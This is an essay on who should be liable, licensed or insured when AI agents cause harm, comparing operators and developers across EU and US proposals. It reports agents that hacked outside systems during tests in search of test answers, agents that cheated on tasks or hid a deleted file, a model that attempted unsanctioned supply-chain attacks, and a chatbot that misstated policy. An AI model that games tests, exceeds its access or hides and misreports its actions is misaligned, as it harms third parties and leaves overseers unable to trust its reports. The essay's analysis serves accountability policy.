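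The draft defined two types of operator. A "frontend operator" benefits from the system's use and has some control over its risks, like the retailer with the refund agent. A "backend operator" continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and support, as a vendor of refund software might. Both would need insurance if the system was on the high-risk list.

The draft also capped operators' liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some economic losses. If one operation of a system harmed several people, they would have to share these amounts. The caps would have made the insurance easier to sell but weakened the incentive to take care. A firm whose agent did €10 million of damage to property would owe €1 million under the draft, however rich it was. Halving a 2% annual chance of that accident would be worth €10,000 a year to the firm,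 so its incentive would be no stronger than that of the uninsured firm with $1 million. The draft left contractual and product liability claims intact, so some victims might have recovered more.

The Commission chose a milder law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive covered only the disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. The European Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in 2025, according to the Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. By then the Commission had already announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025), and it formally did so that October. The Commission had left compulsory insurance out of the 2022 proposal, so the withdrawal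 is little evidence of how governments would have received an insurance mandate.

### When a mandate makes sense

In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, the legal scholars Faure and Li (2022) think the Parliament's approach was too broad. They accept Shavell's reasoning and conclude from it that the law should require financial cover only where an activity may cause serious damage and the person liable may be unable to pay.

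Whether an AI system is classed as "high-risk" is a different question from whether its operator could pay for the harm it causes. Faure and Li point out that the draft EU AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk because it can affect people's dignity, although a bad hiring decision is unlikely to bankrupt the employer. They also imagine a robot waiter. The restaurant can probably pay if the robot drops food on a guest's Chanel dress, but may go bankrupt if it burns several guests.

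By this test, most retailers would not need insurance for a refund agent, while the one-person business with access to a client's systems probably would. But Faure and Li also want evidence of the insolvency risk before legislators act, and that evidence may be hard to get. Victims have little reason to sue an operator who can't pay, so the losses that would justify a mandate may never appear in court records or insurance claims. A legislature could instead estimate the risk from what agents can reach, such as bank accounts and client databases.

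Faure and Li would also place the duty to insure only on the party who controls the activity. Motor insurance works this way. The policy is attached to the car, and the victim claims directly from the car's insurer, which cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the policyholder broke the contract. If the manufacturer was to blame, the insurer can try to recover the money from it afterwards. The Parliament's plan could have required several parties to insure the same agent, which Faure and Li consider a needless expense.

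They add that victims may need a guarantee fund when nobody can identify which system caused the harm. They also see no need to cap liability just because the required insurance has a limit. Without a cap, an operator with more money would remain liable for damage above the insurance limit, which avoids the main weakness of the Parliament's caps.

A US paper, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and suggests that it could apply to developers or deployers. The paper supports strict liability for some harms as well, because negligence law would often leave victims without compensation. Courts are unlikely to find that using an agent for a task was unreasonable in itself, and a victim may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Compulsory insurance might therefore seldom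 pay out unless liability law changed.

They also acknowledge that a mandate would be hard to enforce against people who deliberately misuse AI, especially those running downloaded models. Several of the authors work for the Aioi Nissay Dowa insurance group, which could profit from selling such policies. Their analysis is still worth considering, but this is a reason to look for support from people without the same financial interest.

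### Insurers instead of certifiers

American supporters of insurance now compete with supporters of private certification. Under the certification plans, the government licenses private organizations to check AI developers against safety goals, and developers choose and pay the organization that checks them. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five of these organizations. A certificate would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

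In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Weil (2026) argues that certifiers will be lenient because they want repeat business. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies could shop around for the agency that would give their securities the best rating. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for the harm if it approves a dangerous client. Weil thinks the history of Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that tests electrical products, supports the case for insurance, although supporters of certification cite it too. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electricity's risks because they had to pay when buildings burned down.

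Manufacturers now pay for those tests themselves, and the system still works. Weil argues that it works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they insist on safety. But AI can harm people who never bought anything, and their wishes have little effect on sales.

Weil discusses insurance for developers of the most advanced models, but the point about who pays the certifier applies equally to operators. A consultancy that certifies refund agents and an insurer that covers them both want their clients to come back next year, but the insurer loses money if the agents cause expensive claims.

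But operators would still choose their insurer, and the European Parliament feared they would pick the cheapest policy instead of the best cover. An insurer that charges too little should eventually lose money and correct its prices, but this can take a long time when accidents are rare. An insurer covering ten firms like the careless one in the example would have a better than one-in-three chance of going five years without a claim.

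Weil concedes that the incentive fails for catastrophes so large that the insurer could not pay either. For these risks, he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make them liable for false ones.

### Insurers as gatekeepers

Faure and Li warn mainly against mandating insurance without a working market for it. If the law accepts only insurance, and no insurer will cover a certain type of agent, nobody can legally run it. Insurers would become "de facto licensors of AI", and their refusal would in effect ban a technology that the legislature never decided to ban. They might refuse because the agent is dangerous, or only because they have no data on it.

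Faure and Li propose letting operators prove in other ways that they can pay. A company could set aside reserves, obtain a bank guarantee or join a mutual pool, in which members share each other's losses. BP had no outside insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but covered very large losses from its own resources. Shipowners share liability for oil pollution through mutual associations, and some hospitals do the same for malpractice.

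This helps BP more than it helps a small operator. A firm with $1 million cannot set aside $10 million, and a bank would probably want security before guaranteeing that amount. A pool might work, but someone would have to organize it, and its members would need to know enough about agents to spot a careless member. A mandate is therefore most likely to shut out small operators, who are the best reason for having one.

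Weil is more confident that insurers will offer cover. They insured satellites before any record of satellite losses existed, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. When they lack evidence, they charge more. Weil sees it as "the system working" if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium.

That is convincing if the premium is high because the company is dangerous, but much less so if it is high because the insurer doesn't know how dangerous the company is. Suppose the agent in the example earns $200,000 a year, and the firm's care and expected harm together cost $150,000, so the agent is worth running. If the insurer doubles the $100,000 premium because it lacks data, the firm's costs rise to $250,000 and it switches the agent off. Finding out whether insurers know enough to avoid such mistakes requires evidence about the present market, not just theory.

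Supporters can also reply that somebody has to decide who may operate, and that competing insurers may do it better than a licensing authority. An insurer that turns away a safe operator can lose the premium to a rival, while a licensing authority faces no such loss. This advantage depends on having several insurers. If there are only one or two, a rejected operator might prefer a public authority, which usually has to give reasons and allow an appeal.

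A legislature could reduce the danger by starting with a limit that insurers are already willing to sell and raising it as they gain experience. Victims of smaller accidents would benefit immediately. But the firm in the example has no financial reason to take care until the limit reaches $4 million, so a low starting limit would do little to prevent the most expensive accidents.

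## The case for requiring neither

An operator whose agent harms someone may already owe compensation under contract or negligence law, and it can buy insurance voluntarily. Opponents of licensing and mandatory insurance think this is enough, or would be after modest reforms to liability law. They argue that a retailer, for example, knows better than any official what its refund agent does, so it should choose the precautions and pay if it chooses badly. They also object that licensing or mandatory insurance would make every operator pay in advance, including those that never harm anyone.

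### Newcomers and incumbents

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, called a license an act of exclusion in a Brookings article. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, these licenses protected their holders from competition, and the holders turned the resulting wealth into political power. Broadcasters were supposed to promote fairness and diverse voices in return for their licenses, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed.

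Wheeler's 2024 comparison with radio was about licenses for developers of the largest models, and it only partly fits operators. Two stations cannot share a frequency in the same town, so the FCC has to ration broadcast licenses. A government would not have to ration agent licenses. The FCC also licenses amateur radio operators, and almost anyone who passes the exam can become one. An agent license would be more likely to exclude newcomers through its cost than through a limit on the number issued.

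Much of that cost would be fixed, regardless of the size of the business. The table below uses illustrative assumptions to compare a one-person business with a turnover of £60,000 and a firm with a turnover of £500 million that needs 20 licensed employees. Staff time costs £40 an hour, and the exam takes 12 hours, including study. The table leaves out the insurance premium, which should vary with the risk.

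| First-year cost (illustrative) | One-person business | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| License fees | £300 | £6,000 |
| Exam and study | £480 | £9,600 |
| Written procedures and records | £1,600 | £40,000 |
| Outside audit | £2,000 | £60,000 |
| Arranging insurance | £500 | £20,000 |
| Total | £4,880 | £135,600 |
| Share of turnover | 8.1% | 0.027% |

The small business would pay about 300 times as much as a share of turnover. An owner whose agent saved her £4,000 a year would switch it off, even if its expected harm to others was only £100. Or she might rent an agent from a large vendor that already had a license, in which case the rule would have brought the vendor a customer.

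Most of her cost comes from the audit and the paperwork. With no audit and 10 hours of record-keeping instead of 40, she would pay £1,680, or 2.8% of turnover. The barrier-to-entry argument is therefore much stronger against a demanding license than against a simple one. A legislature could also exempt small businesses, but that would let off many of the operators least able to pay for the harm they cause.

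### One rule for very different agents

Besides being too hard for some operators and too easy for others, a single exam would quickly go out of date. Haykel warns that advances in AI could make even a rigorous safety audit obsolete within weeks or a few months. Questions about general principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, would stay relevant longer but be a weaker test of whether a candidate can handle a particular agent.

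Opponents add that most agents do trivial jobs, which is plausible, and that their operators would still have to pay under a general rule. If 100,000 small businesses each paid the £1,680 above, the rule would have to prevent about £168 million of harm in its first year to be worth its cost. Agents that book restaurant tables seem unlikely to do that much damage.

Customers can also punish a careless business without a regulator's help. In April 2025, a bug kept logging programmers out of Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor's support chatbot falsely told them this was company policy, and many canceled their subscriptions. Haykel writes that Cursor's chief executive apologized, paid refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. But this pressure works only when the people harmed are customers who can leave.

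Opponents of compulsory insurance can cite Faure and Li's warning that a mandate becomes a ban where no insurer will sell cover. Under a voluntary system, an operator that insurers turn away can still run the agent at its own risk.

Opponents can also point out that large companies often ask contractors for proof of insurance before work starts. A bank might demand £5 million of cover from a supplier whose agent makes payments and none from one whose agent formats slides. Few statutes could set limits that precisely. The bank would still have to read the policy, because an ordinary certificate of insurance may not show that the policy excludes AI.

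### The Trump administration and other supporters of existing law

In autumn 2026, senior Trump administration officials said they preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also refused to give AI laboratories a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). When OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible.

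David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, took a similar position when Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. He told them to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Both men were talking about developers, and neither said whether a retailer should need a license or insurance to run a refund agent. Bessent's emphasis on "creators" could also support putting the whole burden on developers. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that the policy leaves open whether the developer or the business using the model should pay.

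The administration has not relied on liability alone either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes its unpublished framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. On 9 October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. By December the administration was offering an incentive instead, through a presidential memo that gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability (Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent a repeat (정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*).

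Some people defend existing law because they expect any replacement to be weaker. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from laws against collusion, their own regulator, and an end to state AI laws.

One can also oppose licensing and still want new duties. In a Brookings article, Wheeler rejects licensing but calls for a new federal agency that would set AI standards and enforce them against everyone, including companies too small for a licensing scheme to cover. His model is the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The manufacturer needed no broadcasting license, but the toy had to stay within a limit on interference. A similar rule for agents might forbid payments above a set amount without a person's approval and let operators decide how to comply.

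At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley argued that regulators usually end up serving the industries they oversee, and suggested a law that would "just let people sue you". By 2026 he supported both liability and regulation, according to *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus had argued for both at the 2023 hearing, and notes that commercial aviation has both. The aviation example is a good answer to Sacks, who treats liability as a reason to reject an approval process. But it does not show that operators need a license, since aviation's rules cover the design of aircraft as well as the people who fly them.

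### Immunity for good governance and compensation without fault

Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two options between a mandate and leaving the law alone.

The milder option is a safe harbor, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it takes specified precautions. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to audit AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. Like the certification plans in Connecticut, this arrangement gives auditors a reason to compete for clients by being lenient. Haykel also doubts that the attorney general would know when an auditor's methods had become obsolete.

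The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect AI developers from claims over errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them. The professionals would be responsible for those errors instead. Developers would have to publish their systems' limits and known failures, and would lose the protection if they were reckless. In effect, the bill relies on licenses that these operators already need to practice their professions.

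Both bills reward developers, but a legislature could offer operators something similar, such as a cap on damages for those that limit their agents' spending and keep logs. A cap of £100,000 would appeal to a large retailer but mean little to a business with £2,000 in the bank, which couldn't pay that much anyway. Haykel also suggests a narrower shield that would block claims only from a company's contract partners and leave outsiders free to sue. That seems fairer, since a partner can negotiate its own terms.

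The other option is no-fault compensation. Victims would have to show that an agent caused a kind of harm the scheme covers, but not that anyone was careless. The US vaccine injury program works this way and has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Haykel proposes starting with a narrow trial, such as a fund for financial agents' unauthorized payments above a minimum amount.

A fund for all agents would be much harder to run than one for vaccine injuries, which are fairly well understood. Agents can cause many kinds of loss, and administrators would have little data for setting contributions. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. Companies might also take less care if a shared fund paid for their mistakes.

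The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund deals with the last problem by trying to recover what it pays out from whoever caused the spill. It pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not. A similar fund could pay the client whose £200,000 of records the one-person business destroyed. But someone would have to finance it, and opponents of compulsory insurance might see little difference between a compulsory premium and a compulsory levy.

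### Unsettled fault, hidden operators and empty bank accounts

Relying on existing law works best when people know what the law is. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Even where someone is liable, a victim who was partly at fault may get nothing. Suppose an American company gives a contractor's agent more access than it needs, and the agent destroys $200,000 worth of the company's records. The contractor is also careless. The table applies the state rules that Haykel describes to this example, but omits South Dakota, which has its own rule.

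| State rule | Where it applies | Company 30% at fault | Company 50% at fault | Company 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | Four states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Claim barred at 50% | 10 states | $140,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Claim barred at 51% | 23 states | $140,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Damages only reduced | 12 states | $140,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Opponents can fairly reply that compulsory insurance would not fill these gaps, since it pays only when the operator is liable. Legislators would have to fix liability law anyway, and should see how well the fix works before adding a mandate. Haykel suggests presuming a developer liable if its agent departed from industry best practice, unless the developer can show that it had reasonable safeguards in place. A legislature could apply the same presumption to operators. In Congress, a draft bill from Representative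 Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

Lawsuits can be slow, which is a problem for this approach. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful by itself, which is true for a company with a lot to lose.

Victims also have to find out what happened. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that its agent had breached a health statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California requires frontier developers to report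 critical incidents within 15 days, but defines them so narrowly that no breach of this kind has clearly qualified.

A wider reporting duty would be a modest change that most opponents of licensing could accept. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a shared record of the facts would make AI harms easier to deal with. A reporting duty would do nothing about operators who hide, but opponents reply that someone who runs an agent from an anonymous account would not apply for a license either. The FCC can find unlicensed radio stations by tracing their signals, but an agent running on a laptop gives off no such signal. This argument is persuasive about people who hide deliberately, though a careless operator might well have registered if the law had required it.

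The case for requiring neither is weakest when the operator has no money. Opponents can say that a client should restrict what a contractor's agent can reach, keep backups and insure its own records. That is sensible advice for a business client, whose own policy could pay without anyone having to prove fault, but it does not help a stranger such as the software maintainer. If the operator is liable but has no assets, clearer rules about fault would not get the victim paid.

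## Whether operators or developers control the risk

A victim who can't collect from an operator who has no money might be able to collect from the company that built the agent. This is much of the appeal of the fourth position, which would place the legal duties, and any insurance requirement, on developers. A handful of companies build the most capable models, while anyone with a laptop can operate an agent, so a regulator or an insurer could examine every major developer but not every operator. The large developers also have more money than most operators and know more about how their models fail.

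Supporters also argue that developers cause the harmful behavior. Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate the AI industry after agents from several laboratories broke into outside computer systems during tests. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) blames reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for achieving its goal and penalize it for failing. Models trained this way may take reckless steps to finish a task, and a retailer that uses such a model cannot retrain it.

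Senator Josh Hawley made the same point more bluntly at a hearing that month. He called agents "a product" and wanted the makers of a reckless product to answer for the damage (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron said in an interview broadcast on 1 December 2026 that AI companies should bear legal responsibility when their agents cause harm. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Liability Should Fall First on AI Companies, Not CEOs* (2026), Macron was asked whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, should be personally liable, and replied, "First, it should be the companies". He was comparing OpenAI with its chief executive, not with a business that uses its agent, so his remark supports the developer-first position less than it seems to.

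### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, shows what a developer-first law might look like. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a system does. If a defect made the system unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable. In design cases, the victim would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect, which would help victims who can't examine the model.

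Because the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, it could help the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, or a business whose account an agent emptied. The EU's new product liability rules would not help either of them.

An operator, which the bill calls a deployer, would not be liable just for owning or using the system. An operator that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. An operator would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach, and could then try to recover its costs from the developer. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss from the case an operator that had neither modified nor misused the system.

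This stand-in rule helps victims, but it exposes operators to the risk that their developer goes bankrupt. If the foundation behind OpenClaw became insolvent, a home user might have to pay for a design fault in the free software, and his right to recover the money from the foundation would be worth little. So there might still be a case for insuring some operators, even under a law that holds developers liable first.

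The bill is also lenient toward careless operators. A retailer that gives its agent a key to the whole payments account and never reads the logs has not modified the agent or intentionally misused it, so a victim would have to sue the retailer under state negligence law. The bill leaves that law in place where the two don't conflict.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley's later bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would cover both operators and developers, but only for hacking. He and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, the day after the hearing. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that requires proof of intent. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions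 raised by agentic AI hacks*).

The bill sets different liability tests for operators and developers, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

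The words "should have known" make the developer's test much stricter than the operator's. An operator might avoid liability by not testing its agent, because it would not know what the agent was going to do, but a developer could not. Before announcing the bill, Hawley said it would make users liable for reckless deployment, which would cover operators who ignored an obvious danger. If the final text requires actual knowledge, it will cover few operators except those who more or less want the hacking to happen.

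Developers would now find it hard to claim they didn't know their agents might do this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the company behind the first such incident could make that claim. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used.

Ohm would also hold both developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Victims of an agent's cyberattack could also sue either of them for damages.

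### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that when two parties could each have prevented an accident, the law should place the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it at the least expense. That party may not be the one most able to pay. Victims are more likely to be compensated if the developer is wealthy, but wealth doesn't make the developer better at preventing mistakes that depend on knowing a particular shop's returns policy.

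The first step is to list what each side can do.

| Source of risk | What the developer can do | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's behavior | Train it, test it and add safeguards | Choose another model |
| Updates | Test each new version before release | Retest the agent, and delay the update if the service allows |
| Instructions | Supply templates and warn of known faults | Write them and correct them |
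| Access | Set cautious defaults | Decide which accounts and tools the agent can use |
| Supervision | Look for the same fault across many customers | Read the logs and approve large transactions |
| Shutdown | Cut off access to a rented model | Cancel the agent's passwords and keys |

Congress may make some of the developer's controls compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But shutting down a model because one retailer's agent is overpaying customers would also cut off every other business that uses it, while the retailer can stop its own agent with almost no disruption.

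To illustrate the test, suppose 10,000 retailers rent the same refund agent. The invented figures below show the yearly cost per retailer.

| Fault | Expected harm | Developer's cost to prevent it | Retailer's cost to prevent it | Cheapest avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads complaints | £1,000 | £200 (£2 million of training and testing, spread over all customers) | £8,000 (an employee checks every refund) | Developer |
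| The instructions leave out the shop's extended returns period | £400 | £300 (someone studies each shop's policy) | £50 (a manager reads the instructions) | Retailer |
| The agent has no spending limit | £600 | £5 (£50,000 to build in a default limit) | £20 (an employee sets one) | Developer |

If the law made retailers pay for misread complaints, each would rather pay £1,000 in compensation than spend £8,000 on checking. Victims would get their money, but the accidents would continue. The retailers might switch to a better agent if they could identify one. If the law instead made the developer pay for everything, the developer would have to spend £300 on a job that a shop manager could do for £50, or find a way to make the manager do it.

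The spending limit shows why it can be a mistake to hold only the developer or only the operator responsible. The developer can build in a default limit at a cost of £5 per customer, but only the retailer knows whether a limit of £100 or £1,000 would suit its business. The cheapest arrangement is probably a low default that the retailer can raise, with the retailer responsible for the consequences if it does.

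Whether the law makes developers or operators pay for harm matters more when the two cannot easily bargain. In theory, if they could, they would agree that whoever could prevent a fault most cheaply should do so, regardless of who the law made pay. A bank and its software supplier might manage this. But a small retailer that accepts a vendor's standard terms does not bargain, and a stranger whom the agent harms has no contract with either the retailer or the vendor.

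### How much depends on the model

The best evidence for the developer-first position comes from tests that give different models the same work. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

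At these rates, an operator that ran 1,000 similar tasks could expect about eight instances of cheating with the best model and 628 with the worst. Few precautions an operator could take are likely to make as much difference as the choice of model.

But the operator usually chooses the model. A retailer using the worst performer could remove nearly all of this risk by switching to the best, without retraining. It might not need a new supplier, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Given these results, the operator could be responsible under the cheapest-cost-avoider test for choosing a riskier model.

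That would be fair only if operators could find out which models are safer, and until recently most could not. Most public safety data come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model. But a retailer that buys a packaged refund service may not know which model it runs on, or may not be told when the vendor replaces it. In those cases, the vendor is better placed to choose the model.

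The tracker also cannot show how much operators contribute to the risk. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences in results reflect the models, not their operators. A test of operators would need to keep the model fixed and vary the instructions, access and supervision. Cheating also does not always harm outsiders, since an agent that games its own performance score may hurt only its operator.

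Changes to instructions can also make a large difference. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that telling 22 models not to cheat on security exercises and threatening penalties cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated. This took only a few lines of text, but an operator could not rely on it, because the sternest instructions made four of the models cheat more.

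A developer can also change the operator's risk without the operator doing anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had turned off some safeguards and simulated every action, so the result does not predict how a refund agent would behave in a shop, but it does show that a newer model is not always safer. A retailer that tested its agent carefully in August could have a riskier one in October if its vendor upgraded the model in between. The developer is much better placed to test for this because it can test once for all its customers.

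### When the developer is the operator

People on all sides of this debate cite the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents were apparently looking for the answers to a security test. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins during their own tests.

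OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, as it did the agent that breached an Australian Medicare website. A law aimed at either operators or developers could have covered both incidents. The incidents are therefore good evidence that laboratories need stricter rules, but they don't help much in deciding whether a retailer or its supplier should pay when a refund agent goes wrong.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The comparison supports operator liability at least as well as developer liability, because the person who left the cage unlocked was the tiger's keeper, who may not have bred it.

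The AI LEAD Act might not have helped Hugging Face much, because it judges most defects as of when the developer sold or distributed the system, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament think the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm. Rules that treat a laboratory as the operator of its own tests would address this problem more directly than product liability does.

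### What the contract leaves with the operator

Even if the law makes a developer responsible, the developer's contract with the operator may leave the operator with most of the loss. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

Suppose a retailer pays £300 a month for its refund agent, and a faulty update costs it £90,000 in mistaken payments before anyone notices. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months of fees, the vendor owes £3,600 and the retailer bears the other £86,400, although it could not have prevented the fault. If the same update cost 10,000 retailers £90,000 each, they would lose £900 million and the vendor would owe £36 million, or 4% of the total.

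When customers agree to cap a vendor's liability at the fees they pay, the vendor has less incentive to take care, just as it would if it had few assets. Even a vendor with billions in the bank may then take too little care.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for some limit on their liability. A vendor that charges every customer £300 a month doesn't know whether a given agent issues refunds for kettles or moves millions between company accounts. With unlimited liability, it would have to raise the price for everyone, inspect each customer or forbid the riskier uses. The customer moving millions knows what is at stake and can buy its own insurance. This argument is strong for losses that depend on how the customer uses the agent, but weak for losses from a faulty update, which the vendor could have caught by testing.

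A cap also binds only the parties to the contract. Someone outside the contract could still sue the vendor for the full loss, if the law recognized the claim. But if that person sued the retailer instead, the retailer might pay in full and could then recover only £3,600 from the vendor.

Some American bills would restrict these terms. The AI LEAD Act would void any term that "unreasonably limits" liability for the harms it covers, though courts would have to decide whether a twelve-month cap is unreasonable. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill would give providers of personal agents duties that no contract could waive, according to *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. Providers would have to act as a prudent person would and keep real-time records that users could review. These records would also help show whether the provider or the user had caused a loss.

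### Ways to share the burden

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from either party, and whoever pays can recover the other's share. In the earlier example, a one-person business with £2,000 runs an agent that destroys a client's records. Suppose the client loses £200,000, and a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the operator 30%. The table ignores legal costs and assumes that the developer can pay.

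| Rule | Developer pays | Operator or its insurer pays | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator is liable, and it has no insurance | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Each side owes only its own share | £140,000 | £2,000 | £142,000 |
| Joint liability | £198,000 | £2,000 | £200,000 |
| Joint liability, and the operator has a £250,000 policy | £140,000 | £60,000 | £200,000 |

If liability is joint and the developer is solvent, the client is fully compensated whether or not the operator has insurance. The operator's policy then mainly protects the developer, which would otherwise have to cover most of the operator's share. The developer might therefore require its customers to carry insurance even if no statute required it. It might also refuse small customers, which would make developers gatekeepers, just as compulsory insurance could make gatekeepers of insurers.

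The AI LEAD Act would make each side "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. This wording is odd because "jointly and severally liable" normally means that each party owes the whole amount. If courts gave more weight to the word "portion", the client would receive £142,000.

Any such scheme also needs a way to set the 70% and the 30%. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts map how the developer, the operator, the user and the agents affected one another. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care people took. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can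 reply that the request was harmless, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mapping the decisions could show which excuse is better, but it would require good logs and probably expert witnesses, which might be worthwhile in a £200,000 case but would make no sense for a £40 refund.

Insurance would be simpler for small operators if it were included in the price of the agent. The developer would buy one policy for all its customers and pay for it with part of each subscription. Operators would avoid the cost of arranging their own cover, and nobody could use the service uninsured. The insurer could also get information about the model from the developer, the only company that has it.

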